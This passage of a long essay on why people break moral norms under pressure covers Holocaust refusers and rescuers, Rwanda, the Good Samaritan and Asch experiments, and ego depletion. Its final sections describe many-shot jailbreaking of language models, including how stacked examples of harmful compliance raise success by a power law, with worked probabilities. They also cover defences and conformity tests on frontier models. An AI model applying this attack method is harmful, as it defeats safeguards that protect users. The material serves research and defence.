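Commichau took no action against Sibille, and the major did not bring the matter up when they met five days later. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's report of the first trial, *Germans Sentenced for Murder of Jews in Ukrainian Township*, records Sibille's testimony that Commichau had called him a "softie" but had not punished him.

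Prescott and colleagues cite an analysis of 85 documented cases in which soldiers, SS men or policemen refused to shoot Jews or Soviet prisoners. Forty-nine of the men suffered no consequences. Superiors reprimanded 15, transferred 14, had five investigated, sent three to combat units and imprisoned one, and some men faced more than one of these. The historian David Kitterman found 135 cases of refusal by individuals or groups, and no one had died for it, according to Deseret News' *Not All Died for Trying to Protect Jews*. He noted that German army courts imposed some 50,000 death sentences, a few for offences as small as stealing mail.

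Refusals like these are recorded mainly when the refuser lives to describe them, so the counts could miss men whom an officer shot on the spot. But defence lawyers after the war needed such a case. *The "cowardly" executioner* (1985), which Goldhagen wrote long before his dispute with Browning, reports 14 trials in which defendants claimed that refusing would have meant death, a concentration camp or a penal unit. No court accepted the claim. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency quotes his conclusion that the lawyers could not produce a single man executed or sent to a camp for refusing to kill Jews.

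A soldier's choice depended on what he expected to happen if he refused, and one who had never seen anyone refuse may have honestly feared for his life. Defendants' claims to have felt this fear are not good evidence of it, since it was their best excuse. Werner Schwenker, a detective who shot Jews at Kołomyja, was franker. In testimony printed in 70 Voices' *My Chances of Promotion Would Be Spoilt*, he said that he had not feared death but had worried that his superior and others would think him a coward and that this would hurt him later.

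Superiors seem to have been much less tolerant of men who encouraged others to refuse. In November 1941 First Lieutenant Klaus Hornig refused to take part in shooting 780 Soviet prisoners and told his men that the order was illegal. A court acquitted him of disobedience but convicted him of undermining his troops' fighting spirit. He was still in Buchenwald when the war ended. This is only one case, but it fits Kühl's argument that an organisation can tolerate individuals who drop out as long as the work goes on. It is also consistent with Milgram's results, in which most participants stopped after two peers refused to continue.

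### Ways of saying no

The sociologist Matthew Hollander studied how people refuse by listening to recordings of more than a hundred of Milgram's sessions. In a 2015 article, he described six forms of resistance. Participants fell silent or hesitated, groaned or swore under their breath, or laughed. More openly, they spoke to the learner, questioned the experimenter, or said that they wanted to stop. Obedient participants also used all six, but defiant ones objected earlier and more openly. Nearly all the defiant participants said that they wanted to stop, compared with about one in five of those who went to 450 volts.

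Part of this difference is true by definition, because a participant could hardly end the session without saying that he wanted to. The one in five who stated their refusal and then took it back under prompting are more informative. The earlier timing is also informative, but ambiguous. Speaking up early may make it easier to stop, because a person who has pressed twenty switches has to explain to himself why the twenty-first is different. Or those who cared most about the learner may have spoken up first and would have stopped anyway.

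The officers in Belarus differed in much the same way. Nöll waited, asked for confirmation and called for volunteers without telling Major Commichau that he objected. Commichau could respond to silence as Milgram's experimenter did, by repeating the instruction. Sibille, by contrast, said "never". Nöll had two or three days, and the Darmstadt judges thought he could have gone to see Commichau, whom he knew well, or sent his lieutenant, to point out that Nöll's area contained only old men, women and children.

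### Rescuers and the people who asked them

Refusing to shoot meant not doing something, usually once and at little risk. Hiding a Jewish family could take months of secrecy, and in occupied Poland the Germans punished it with death. We would therefore expect rescuers to be fewer than refusers, and more unusual people.

Samuel Oliner, a sociologist who survived the war as a Jewish boy in Poland by passing as a Christian, and his wife Pearl Oliner studied what was unusual about rescuers. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), they interviewed some 400 rescuers and more than 100 people who had lived in the same occupied countries and had not rescued anyone. Rescuers more often described warm families in which parents explained the rules instead of hitting the children, and taught them to treat everyone decently, not only their own group. The Oliners used the word "extensivity" for this readiness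 to feel attached to others and responsible for people outside one's own group. Many rescuers had acted because a church or someone they respected expected it, or because they felt for the person in front of them, so the Oliners did not portray most of them as solitary people of principle.

Both groups were recalling their childhoods some forty years later, and the rescuers already knew they had behaved well. People honoured for courage may have more reason than those who did nothing to look for memories of a mother who taught it. The Oliners' comparison is good evidence that the two groups saw themselves differently, but weaker evidence that upbringing made them act differently.

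Varese and Yaish (2000), in *The importance of being asked*, reanalyzed the Oliners' data to study the circumstances of rescue. They found that a direct request for help greatly increased the chance that a person would rescue someone, and that few people who were asked refused. An earlier version, *Altruism*, explains why a request might matter so much. A person willing to help might not know how to begin, and might also fear that the stranger asking was an informer. A request gave him a way to begin, and he could guard against informers by helping people he knew or people sent by someone he trusted.

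Jews in hiding chose carefully whom to ask for help, because one wrong choice could kill them, so the responses they got don't show that almost anybody would have helped if asked. Varese and Yaish suggest that rescuers had signalled their willingness to help, and that people then came to them. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 adults in a town would hide a fugitive on request. If fugitives make careful enquiries and approach 50 people, 45 of whom belong to the willing 100, then 90% of those they ask will help, although asking at random would succeed only 10% of the time.

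The same arithmetic affects the study of character. In that imaginary town, 55 willing people are never asked to help, and a researcher who interviews them later will count them as non-rescuers. Comparing them with the rescuers would make character look less important than it was, while the high success rate of requests would make being asked look more important than it was. Rescue took both a disposition to help and an opportunity, and it's hard to say which mattered more because each partly determined who had the other.

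Another problem is that researchers can find only some of the rescuers. The *Fact Sheet on Holocaust Rescue* estimates that between 500,000 and a million people in Europe helped Jews. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has honoured fewer than 30,000, and normally honours only people who risked their lives. Studies that start from its lists therefore leave out most people who gave a loaf of bread or a bed for one night, and make rescuers look more like a separate kind of person than they probably were.

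Some rescuers offered help before anyone asked for it. *The Rescue of Jews by Non-Jews* describes the Broniaks, a couple in a Warsaw suburb who saw trains taking Jews to Treblinka and built a hiding place in their flat. They didn't know any Jews, so Mr Broniak went to a railway station where a Jewish work gang was labouring, befriended one of the men and offered him the shelter. The man survived there until September 1944. The same account describes this as the pure form of rescue and most cases as less clear-cut.

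### People who killed and also saved

The labels "killer", "bystander" and "rescuer" fit Rwanda badly. In 1994, Hutu extremists there led the killing of about 800,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority, in 100 days. The sociologist Luft (2015), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide*, analysed 31 published interviews with Hutu who had taken part and compared them with human rights reports and court records. Luft found that the same person had often killed on one day, held back on another and saved somebody on a third.

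Olivier, whom an interviewer described as a thoroughly willing executioner, showed a safe path to a Tutsi neighbour, a boy who was trying to escape. He explained that he had been alone at the time, and that saving someone was hard in a big group. A militiaman paid a soldier 5,000 Rwandan francs, about 25 dollars, to spare a girl he knew. Luft writes in a later essay, *Genocide*, that the militiaman killed many other people. A third man begged a local official not to harm his Tutsi parents-in-law, and the official agreed on condition that he join the front of the attack on others.

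Luft gives four explanations for these changes. Some people had money to buy themselves out, and organisers commonly fined shirkers about 2,000 francs. Personal ties led people to protect particular Tutsi, but usually only when no other killers were nearby. People also watched what happened to those who refused. Finally, killing became easier with repetition. Killers forced a man named Jean-Baptiste to strike a victim to save his Tutsi wife. He recoiled at the first blood, but later said that "we got used to it". Luft argues that killing led people to see their neighbours as less than human, and that they had not needed to see them that way to start. Browning's policemen seem to have changed in a similar way after Józefów.

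Luft compares two places to show the effect of watching others. In Butare, where about a quarter of the people were Tutsi, a prefect who opposed the killing kept the peace for two weeks. The extremists then dismissed and killed him and brought in outsiders to begin the massacres. Many Hutu who had held back then joined in. In Giti, the mayor travelled around to prevent attacks, and most Tutsi survived. But outside militias never reached Giti, and the mainly Tutsi rebel army soon captured it, so it is hard to know how long he could have kept preventing attacks. She notes that the rebels later killed Hutu civilians there.

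Thirty-one interviews cannot show how common such changes were, and men who have confessed to killing benefit from saying they also saved someone. Luft discarded statements that differed sharply from the other testimony and reports, which guards against invention but may also have removed true accounts from unusual people. Some of the cases are better described as duress than as overrides. One man beheaded his dying brother while someone held a gun to his own head, and Hutu who refused, unlike the German policemen, faced a real danger of death. Olivier's case is closer to an override, because when nobody could see him he did what he had apparently thought right all along, at least for a boy he knew.

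### Why some and not others

Character explains some of what these people did. Hornig and the Broniaks did more than their circumstances required, and it would be unreasonable to describe them without mentioning what sort of people they were. But the idea that rescuers are a fixed type of person fits the evidence from Rwanda poorly, and Sibille's Nazi record would not have predicted what he did.

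The evidence that upbringing matters depends heavily on people's memories, and the parts that are easier to check, such as religion, do little to distinguish those who refused or rescued from those who did not. Hornig was a devout Catholic and Sibille may have acted partly from faith, but most Rwandans shared one religion, and both killers and rescuers belonged to it.

Independence has better support, though the term covers several things. Nechama Tec's 1986 study covered nearly 200 rescuers and more than 300 Jewish survivors, according to *Rescuers, Holocaust*. She thought that rescuers tended to stand a little apart from their communities and were used to going their own way. The Oliners did not find that their rescuers were outsiders. The pattern is clearer among soldiers. Lieutenant Buchmann, of the battalion at Józefów, had a business to go home to, and Hugh Thompson at My Lai belonged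 to another unit, so both depended less on the approval of the men doing the killing. Independence does not explain Sibille, who was a teacher like Nöll and as exposed to the disapproval of fellow officers.

Opportunity is the best-supported explanation for rescue, after accounting for the effect of careful asking. The historian Fulbrook (2026) compares regions of occupied Europe and stresses how local power structures and a sense of community shaped what non-Jews did. These local differences resemble the contrast between Butare and Giti, and they help explain why whole towns behaved differently even though their inhabitants were presumably much alike.

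Early refusal is the most interesting explanation and the least tested. Buchmann, Leopold W. and Sibille all objected before the shooting began, and none of them is known to have fired a shot. Killing seems to make later killing easier, so the first refusal is especially important. Still, Olivier had already killed when he saved the boy, so it was still possible to refuse later. The men who objected early were also not randomly assigned to do so, and their objections may have reflected strong conviction more than they helped the men keep to it. Sibille's company is closer to a fair test. Its soldiers had not chosen their commander and had shown no special scruples, yet they killed no Jews that October because Sibille had refused the major.

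## The Good Samaritan experiment: haste, mental load and tiredness

In the shock experiments and the massacres, someone in authority demanded the harm, but people also neglect duties they believe in when nobody tells them to. Afterwards they often say they were in a hurry, had too much on their minds or were tired. In December 1970 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson tested the effect of hurry on students training for the ministry.

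### Forty students and a man in a doorway

The idea for the experiment came from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite, who assisted in the temple, pass by a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops and looks after him. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, imagined the priest and the Levite as busy men preoccupied with religion. They predicted that people in a hurry would be less likely to help, and that thinking about religion and ethics would not make people more helpful.

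Students at Princeton Theological Seminary filled in questionnaires about their religious beliefs. Each later came alone to a second session, where an assistant gave him a passage to read and asked him to record a three-to-five-minute talk about it. Some students read the parable of the Good Samaritan, and others read a passage about jobs that suit seminary graduates. The assistant then said the building was short of space and drew a map to an office next door. He told some students that they were late and should hurry, others that everything was ready for them, and the rest that it would be a few minutes yet but they might as well head over.

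The route led through an alley, where a shabbily dressed man sat slumped in a doorway with his head down and his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as each student passed. If a student stopped, the man said that he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and would be fine after a rest. He worked for the experimenters and did not know which instructions a student had received. He scored each student from 0, for not noticing that he might need help, to 5, for refusing to leave him.

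Sixteen of the 40 students offered some help, even if only by telling someone else about him. The rate was 63% among those with time to spare, 45% in the middle group and 10% among those who thought they were late.

These percentages are based on very few people. The published averages imply that 5 of 8 students with time to spare helped, along with 10 of 22 in the middle group and 1 of 10 who were late. The middle group was larger because of a mistake in assigning students. The 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45% for the late group, and from about 24% to 91% for the group with time to spare. Hurry probably made a difference, since it significantly predicted both whether students helped and how much, but 10% is a poor estimate of how often hurried people help.

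Darley and Batson's more famous finding, about the parable, has weaker support. They reported that students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan were not significantly more likely to help than the others, and that on several occasions one of them literally stepped over the man. But 53% of the students with the parable helped, compared with 29% of those with the passage about jobs. A difference of that size between groups of 19 and 21 could easily be chance, or it could be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. Researchers would need about 60 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Darley and Batson wrote of the topic's "lack of effect", but acknowledged a few lines later that the results leaned towards the parable making students more likely to help.

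The parable may have increased helping only among students who had time to act on it. Among students with time to spare, those assigned the parable averaged 3.8 on the helping scale and the others 1.7. Among late students, the averages were 1.0 and 0.5. This would fit the conclusion that Cialdini and his co-authors drew from their parking garage study, that a norm influences people mainly while their attention is on it. However, the comparison among students with time to spare is between five students and three, and the interaction between hurry and topic was not significant.

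None of the measures of religious belief predicted who would help. Among the 16 students who helped, those with strictly orthodox beliefs were more likely to insist on staying, sometimes until the actor grew panicky that the next student would arrive. Darley and Batson interpreted this as a difference in styles of helping, but they found it by searching the data from a very small group after the experiment.

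### Oblivious or torn

The seminarians probably held the norm. Nobody asked them beforehand whether it was wrong to walk past a sick stranger, but they were preparing for a profession built around helping people. Afterwards, almost all of those who had been in a hurry mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, so they still applied the norm once they had time to think.

There are three ways to explain why they broke it. A student may not have realized that the man needed help. He may have seen the need and put something else first. Or he may have seen it and wanted to stop, but lacked the self-control to do what he thought right.

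Darley and Batson found signs of the first two. Some students said that, because of the time pressure, they had not seen the situation in the alley as calling for an ethical decision. The scores of the ten late students averaged 0.7, or 7 points in total. The one who helped scored at least 2, so the other nine shared at most 5 points. Each of them scored 0 or 1, so at least four scored 0, meaning they did not notice a person in need. By the same arithmetic, at least two scored 1, meaning they noticed him and walked on.

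The experimenters sometimes had to rely on a questionnaire filled in afterwards to tell whether a student had failed to notice that the man might need help (scored 0) or had noticed and not helped (scored 1). Students who had ignored the man had a good reason to say that they had noticed nothing, so the scores may overstate how many were oblivious. Some students who did not stop seemed agitated and anxious when they arrived, which suggests that they had seen something wrong. Darley and Batson thought that these students were torn between helping the man and helping the experimenter, who was counting on them to arrive, and attributed their failure to stop to "conflict, rather than callousness".

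Batson and other colleagues tested this idea in 1978 by separating hurry from obligation. They sent 40 students at the University of Kansas to another building, telling some that they were late and others that they had plenty of time. They also told half the students that their participation mattered a great deal to the experimenter, and the other half that it was not essential. Students who were late for something unimportant usually stopped for a man slumped along the way, while those who were late for something important seldom did. If hurry by itself made people callous, it should have done so whether or not anyone was depending on them. But the experiment was as small as the first one, and an important errand can also absorb a person's attention, so the result does not rule out that some students failed to notice the man needed help.

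In *Moral Character, Moral Behavior*, a chapter of his 2002 book, Doris doubts the conflict explanation. He finds it hard to believe that the Princeton students thought their duty to the experimenter very weighty, since they had only just met him and were earning $2.50. He is probably right that few of them would have ranked punctuality above a man's health if asked. But their duty to the experimenter was definite, and someone was waiting. It was less clear that the man in the doorway needed help, because Darley and Batson wanted him to look as if he might be drunk or even dangerous. Doris argues that such a sight was unusual enough in Princeton to suggest that something was seriously wrong. Even so, people can act on a small, certain obligation instead of a large, uncertain one without judging it more important. Milgram's participants similarly found it awkward to walk out on a scientist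 they had promised to help.

Two bystander experiments, which Doris also describes, help to distinguish people who don't realise that someone needs help from people who do but are torn about what to do. In one, Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin had students fill in questionnaires while a woman behind a curtain seemed to fall and cry out in pain. Of the students who were alone, 70% offered help, compared with 7% of those who sat with a stranger who did not react. The students who did nothing seemed relaxed. They said they had been unsure what had happened or had thought it was not serious, and that they would readily help in a real emergency.

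In the other experiment, Latané and Darley had students talk over an intercom with a person who then seemed to have a seizure. Every student who thought nobody else could hear it intervened, compared with 62% of those who thought they were in a larger group. The students who had done nothing after six minutes were agitated. They knew that somebody was in trouble but not whether it was up to them to act. A bystander's anxiety is therefore probably a sign that they have recognised an emergency. The late seminarians seem to have included both anxious people who had recognised one and calm people who had not.

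More recent work supports the idea that people weigh their time against other people's needs. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* describes experiments in which people were more willing to help a friend if they had recalled an occasion when they did not experience time as zero-sum (one person's gain is another's loss) than if they had recalled the opposite. But being willing to help a friend is different from stopping for a groaning stranger.

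Readers of the 1973 study seem reluctant to accept that being a few minutes late matters so much. In *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982) had people read the study and then predict who would help in similar situations. The readers generalised only weakly from it. They may have kept believing that good people stop, as the audiences who heard about Milgram's experiment did. But the study had only ten late students, so some of their caution was sensible.

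### Deadlines without a victim

The seminarians in a hurry had less time to think, and they also had somebody waiting for them. Researchers can study the effect of having less time to think on its own by giving people only a few seconds to make a decision.

The usual theory is that careful reasoning takes time and mental effort, so people who face a deadline or have to keep something else in mind fall back on quick intuitions. That does not necessarily make them behave worse. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* describes the prediction that, in dilemmas where harming one person would save many, hurried people should more often stick to the rule against harming anyone, because they have no time to count the lives that would be saved. But these dilemmas test what people judge to be right, whereas the seminarians had trouble acting on their judgment.

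On honesty, a 2012 study by Shaul Shalvi and colleagues suggested the opposite. Participants rolled a die in private and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. The experimenters could not catch any individual lying, but honest reports should average 3.5. People with a tight time limit reported higher numbers than people without one, and the researchers concluded that people's first impulse is to serve themselves and that honesty takes time. Later researchers repeated one of the study's experiments with much larger samples and did not find the difference. A 2019 meta-analysis, on which Shalvi also worked, found that pushing people to rely on intuition made them more dishonest on average, but not when the lie would hurt a specific person.

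David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people were more generous when they decided quickly. Members of a group chose how much of their money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. People who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least that long. When 21 laboratories repeated the test, they found this difference only if they left out everyone who had missed the deadline. Leaving those people out can bias the comparison, because the deadline was assigned at random but the people who met it may differ from those who didn't. People who decide quickly may be more generous to begin with, or may have understood the game less well.

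*The effect of time pressure and ego depletion on young children's helping* likewise describes the findings on adults as contradictory. Some studies found more cooperation under time pressure and others more selfishness. One attributed the selfishness to information avoidance, meaning that hurried people were less inclined to find out things that might have made them act differently. Information avoidance is partway between not noticing and choosing not to help, since a person can decide not to look. In at least one study, children aged three to seven shared more stickers when hurried than when they had to wait.

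Having less time to think therefore has no reliable effect on whether people keep to their norms. This does not contradict the seminary experiment, because a player in an economic game is shown the choice, however short the deadline, while the student in the alley had to notice that he had one. The student also had a reason to keep walking that had nothing to do with his own gain.

### Does self-control run out?

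The theory of ego depletion, which the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, is the best-known modern version of the idea that a person can see what is right and lack the strength to do it. According to the theory, self-control draws on a limited store that shrinks with use. Someone who has spent all day holding her temper should have less left in the evening to resist telling a convenient lie. The theory would explain a situational override, because the person keeps the norm but loses the ability to act on it.

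Psychologists usually test the theory with two tasks in a row. One group starts with a task that demands self-control and the other with an easier one. Both groups then do a second task that demands self-control. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task. An early meta-analysis of such experiments found a medium-sized effect. Later ones raised doubts about whether there was any effect and found signs of bias in the literature.

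Groups of laboratories then ran the test together, using methods they had fixed in advance. Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues tested 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories for *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect (2016)*. The difference between the two groups' averages was 0.04 standard deviations (d = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

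Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, another leading proponent of the theory, objected that researchers had used this task less than the older ones. Discover's *the end of ego depletion theory* expressed doubt that they would have complained about a positive result, but welcomed their plan to run their own large test. Vohs and her colleagues reported that test in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect (2021)*. It had 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, each of which used one of two procedures. The effect was 0.06 and not statistically significant. The data were four times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the hypothesis of an effect around 0.30.

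The most favourable of the large tests is *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect (2020)*, with 1,775 participants in 12 laboratories. The tiring task was to name the ink colour of words that spell other colours, and the second task was to look away from a sudden flash. The effect size was 0.10, which was statistically significant, and it rose to 0.16 when the researchers excluded people who might have been responding at random. Even at 0.16, a random person from the tired group would do worse than a random person from the other group only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

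None of these laboratories measured moral behaviour, and naming colours for a few minutes is not much like going a night without sleep. In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and her colleagues found a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue, but doing badly may have made people feel more tired. Real exhaustion could still make people behave worse. The replications undermine the more specific claim that ordinary acts of self-control use up a resource needed for the next one.

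Depletion cannot explain the seminary result in any case, because the late students had filled in the same questionnaires and prepared the same talks as the others. The groups differed only in what the assistant told them as they left.

Some of the men who killed under orders had more reason to be tired. Major Trapp's battalion set off for Józefów at two in the morning, and Nöll's platoon had just come back from a night operation when Zimber read out the order. Fatigue may have dulled some of them, but the dozen or so who handed in their rifles at Józefów had been up as long as the rest. Nöll had days to think it over and saw clearly what was wrong, but like the more anxious seminarians, he put something else first.

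## The Petrified Forest signs and many-shot jailbreaking: the example of others

Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona are not under orders and are seldom in a hurry. Fossilised wood lies all over the ground, and most visitors obey the rule against taking it. But the park estimated that it was losing 14 tons a year, mostly in small pieces, and its managers announced this on prominent signs. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who had run the littering study in the hospital garage, suspected that the signs encouraged theft, because visitors also learned from them that many other people were taking wood.

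### Four signs

Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested this on three of the park's paths. They laid 20 marked pieces of wood along each path, put one of four signs at the start, and came back two hours later to count what was missing. They rotated the signs among the paths over five weekends, and 2,655 people took part without knowing it.

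| Sign | Type of norm | Pieces taken | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | Injunctive, worded as a prohibition | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | Injunctive, worded as a request | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park" | Descriptive, about good behaviour | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
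| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | Descriptive, about theft | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |

Visitors who read that many others had taken wood stole nearly five times as much as those who read the prohibition. That sign also led to a significantly higher theft rate than the other three signs pooled together. But the difference between the two signs describing what past visitors did could easily be chance (p = 0.166). The tests treat every piece of wood as a separate decision, although one family could have pocketed several, so they overstate how certain the results are.

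The paper reports no results for paths without a sign, so it doesn't establish whether the message about theft increased stealing or only deterred it less than the other three signs did. *Yes!*, a popular book that Cialdini later co-wrote, gives a theft rate of 2.92% without a sign. If that figure is right, the message about theft nearly tripled stealing, but theft was also higher with the polite request and the praise for honest visitors than with no sign.

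According to Cialdini, the message conveyed two conflicting norms. It implied that taking wood was wrong, but it also drew attention to how many people did it, and people often treat what others do as evidence of what is sensible. Cialdini calls this social proof. The message was also misleading, because fewer than 5% of visitors took wood. With about a million visitors a year, that was still enough to do a great deal of damage.

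Scarcity may explain part of the result. Cialdini tells of a former student whose fiancée, normally honest, read the park's sign and whispered that they had better get theirs now. She may have concluded that stealing was normal, or that the wood would soon be gone.

Many of the thieves probably held the norm against stealing. The researchers got their wood from the park's "conscience pile" of pieces that visitors had stolen and later mailed back, often with profuse apologies. In some of the letters sent with such parcels, visitors blame the wood for bad luck, which is closer to fear than to conscience. Still, few people who had never minded stealing would pay to return a piece when nobody knew they had it.

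The park's managers kept their signs. Rangers had interviewed visitors, who said that hearing about the thefts would make them less likely to steal. People may be no better at predicting how others' thefts would affect them than Milgram's audiences were at predicting whether they would obey.

### A finding that did not travel well

If people copy bad behaviour, they should copy good behaviour too, and in 2008 Cialdini and two colleagues reported that they did. Guests at an American hotel reused their towels more often when a card told them that most guests did so (44%) than when it only asked them to protect the environment (35%). In 2014 Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter repeated the experiment in two German hotels. Any card increased reuse there, but the one about other guests worked no better than the ordinary appeal. Reuse was already high in Germany, which left less room for improvement.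 A later analysis that pooled the towel experiments still favoured a modest effect. Other people's example therefore seems to matter on average, but its effect in a particular place is hard to predict.

### Asch's lines

A visitor who takes a piece of wood gains something by it, and other people's thefts may be only an excuse. Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, studied whether people would follow others when they gained nothing by it and could see that the others were wrong. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how he seated a student in a row of young men who, without the student's knowledge, all worked for the experimenter. Everyone took turns saying aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all the others gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn.

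The 123 students who faced a unanimous group gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for people who matched the lines without this pressure. About a quarter of the students never gave a wrong answer, and a few went along with the group almost every time. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, complains that textbooks present the experiment as showing conformity although most of the answers were independent (about 68% on his figures, 63% on those in Asch's article).

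Answering truthfully is a norm, though a minor one when the question is about the length of a line. Nearly all the students told Asch afterwards that independence was better than conformity. Some who resisted thought the group was probably right but felt obliged to say what they saw. Some who yielded quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right". They broke no norm, because they said what they had come to believe. Others did not want to spoil the results. Many who yielded suspected that the rest of the group was following the first speaker, and going along despite that suspicion looks like a small situational override. All the students who yielded underestimated how often they had done so.

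Asch then varied the number of opponents:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

In Asch's experiments, three or four people had about as much influence as fifteen. Bond (2005) points out in *Group Size and Conformity* that Asch's publications disagree about how large some of his groups were, and that no one else had tried a group of more than nine with this task. When Bond pooled 125 experiments, conformity rose slightly with group size if people answered aloud and face to face, though groups of three to seven had broadly similar effects. It rose more steeply in ten experiments where people sat in separate booths and believed the others would not learn their answers.

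A single ally made much more difference than extra opponents. When one other person gave the correct answers, students went wrong only a quarter as often. Even when the ally chose a line further from the correct length than the group's choice, the error rate dropped to 9%. In another version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and students' errors immediately rose to about the usual level. When he left for an appointment instead, errors rose less.

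### Does Asch's result hold up?

In 2021 Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated Asch's experiment at the University of Bern with five confederates and 202 usable participants. In *The power of social influence* (2023), they report an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's, which fell to 25% when they paid participants one franc for each correct answer. They also asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. For example, 72% of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates had said yes, compared with 29% when they had said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Participants had to answer in front of the group, so this doesn't show that anyone's politics changed.

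Conformity varies across studies. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* mentions a 1980 British replication that found almost no conformity. Its participants were engineering, mathematics and chemistry students, who may have been unusually confident about measurement. Bond and Smith, in *Culture and conformity*, pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s.

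### How a language model learns from its prompt

A person can get a language model to translate English words into French without asking it to. They can write several English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one English word on its own, and the model will supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning, and each example a "shot". It works without changing the model's weights, because a model trained to continue text has learned that a pattern that has held for ten lines usually holds for the eleventh. A mechanism called attention lets the model use any earlier part of the prompt when it chooses the next word, so the earlier pairs can shape the new answer.

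Researchers still debate what happens inside the model. One theory is that examples in the prompt change its internal activity much as brief training on them would, but only for that conversation.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In-context learning can also bring out behaviour that developers have trained a model to avoid. In *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) put examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests into a single prompt, followed by a new harmful request. A few examples had little effect, but with hundreds, the leading models of the time often complied. The attack had only recently become possible, because earlier models could not read such long prompts.

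The effect grew by a regular law. Researchers measure it by how improbable a harmful reply is, using the quantity L = −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives that reply. L is large when the reply is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. Anil and his co-authors found that L falls as a power of the number of examples n:

L = C / n^α

Here C and α are constants that depend on the model and the task. Suppose C is 8 and α is 0.5. With one example, L is 8 and the reply has a probability of 0.03%. Each fourfold increase in examples halves L, so the probability rises to 1.8% with 4 examples, 14% with 16, 37% with 64, and 61% with 256. An attacker who sees little effect from four examples therefore cannot conclude that the model is safe.

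Rylan Schaeffer, one of the co-authors, writes that learning from examples often follows the same kind of law when the task is harmless. This is the main reason to doubt that the examples persuade the model of anything. The model picks up compliance through the same ability it uses to learn translation from a list of examples, so developers cannot simply remove that ability.

### What developers have done since

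According to Schaeffer, more of the usual safety training raised the number of examples an attacker needed but did not change the law by which adding examples made the attack more successful. Altering the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, had more success with training. They trained one of Meta's small Llama models on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and others containing many examples of bad behaviour followed by a proper refusal. This greatly flattened the curve and in some tests removed the slope altogether, so adding examples helped the attacker little or not at all. The model also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. They tested only one small model, with prompts of at most 48 examples, so the result may not hold for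 larger models with much longer prompts.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added a single example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after everything the user had written. On a small Llama model, this cut the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%. On the larger GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from about 10% to about 4%. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed.

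*Constitutional adapters* (2026) cites earlier findings that a long conversation, even a harmless one, can make a model less likely to refuse, and that models attend less to the operator's instructions as a conversation goes on. Defences that acted directly on the model's internal activity stayed effective at every length tested. Some of the effect of hundreds of examples may therefore come from the length of the prompt. But length cannot explain all of it, because adding one refusal at the end lengthens the prompt and yet nearly restores the model's usual behaviour.

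### Asch's test on frontier models

In October 2026 the computer scientists Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ran a version of Asch's experiment on six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). They gave each model ten sentences with a missing word, 100 times each, to find out which words it preferred. They then offered it a choice between two words, along with two fillers, either with no further information or with the supposed answers of up to ten "other participants", who all chose whichever of the two words the model had picked less often.

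All six models shifted towards the group's choice. When the group chose a word that the model sometimes used, the model picked that word 22 percentage points more often with one other participant and 49 points more often with ten. The effect grew until there were five other participants, and changed by less than three points between five and ten. At ten, it ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The shift was about 30 points for a word close in meaning that the model had never offered, and zero for a word that gave the sentence a very different meaning.

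Choosing between two good words is a matter of taste, and it may be sensible to defer to other people. Asch's students knew the right answer, yet some still yielded when the line was seven inches off. The models, by contrast, almost never adopted a word that did not fit. None of the questions involved harm, whereas in a persuasion trial experimenters told a model that other models had already complied with an objectionable request.

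### More examples, more compliance

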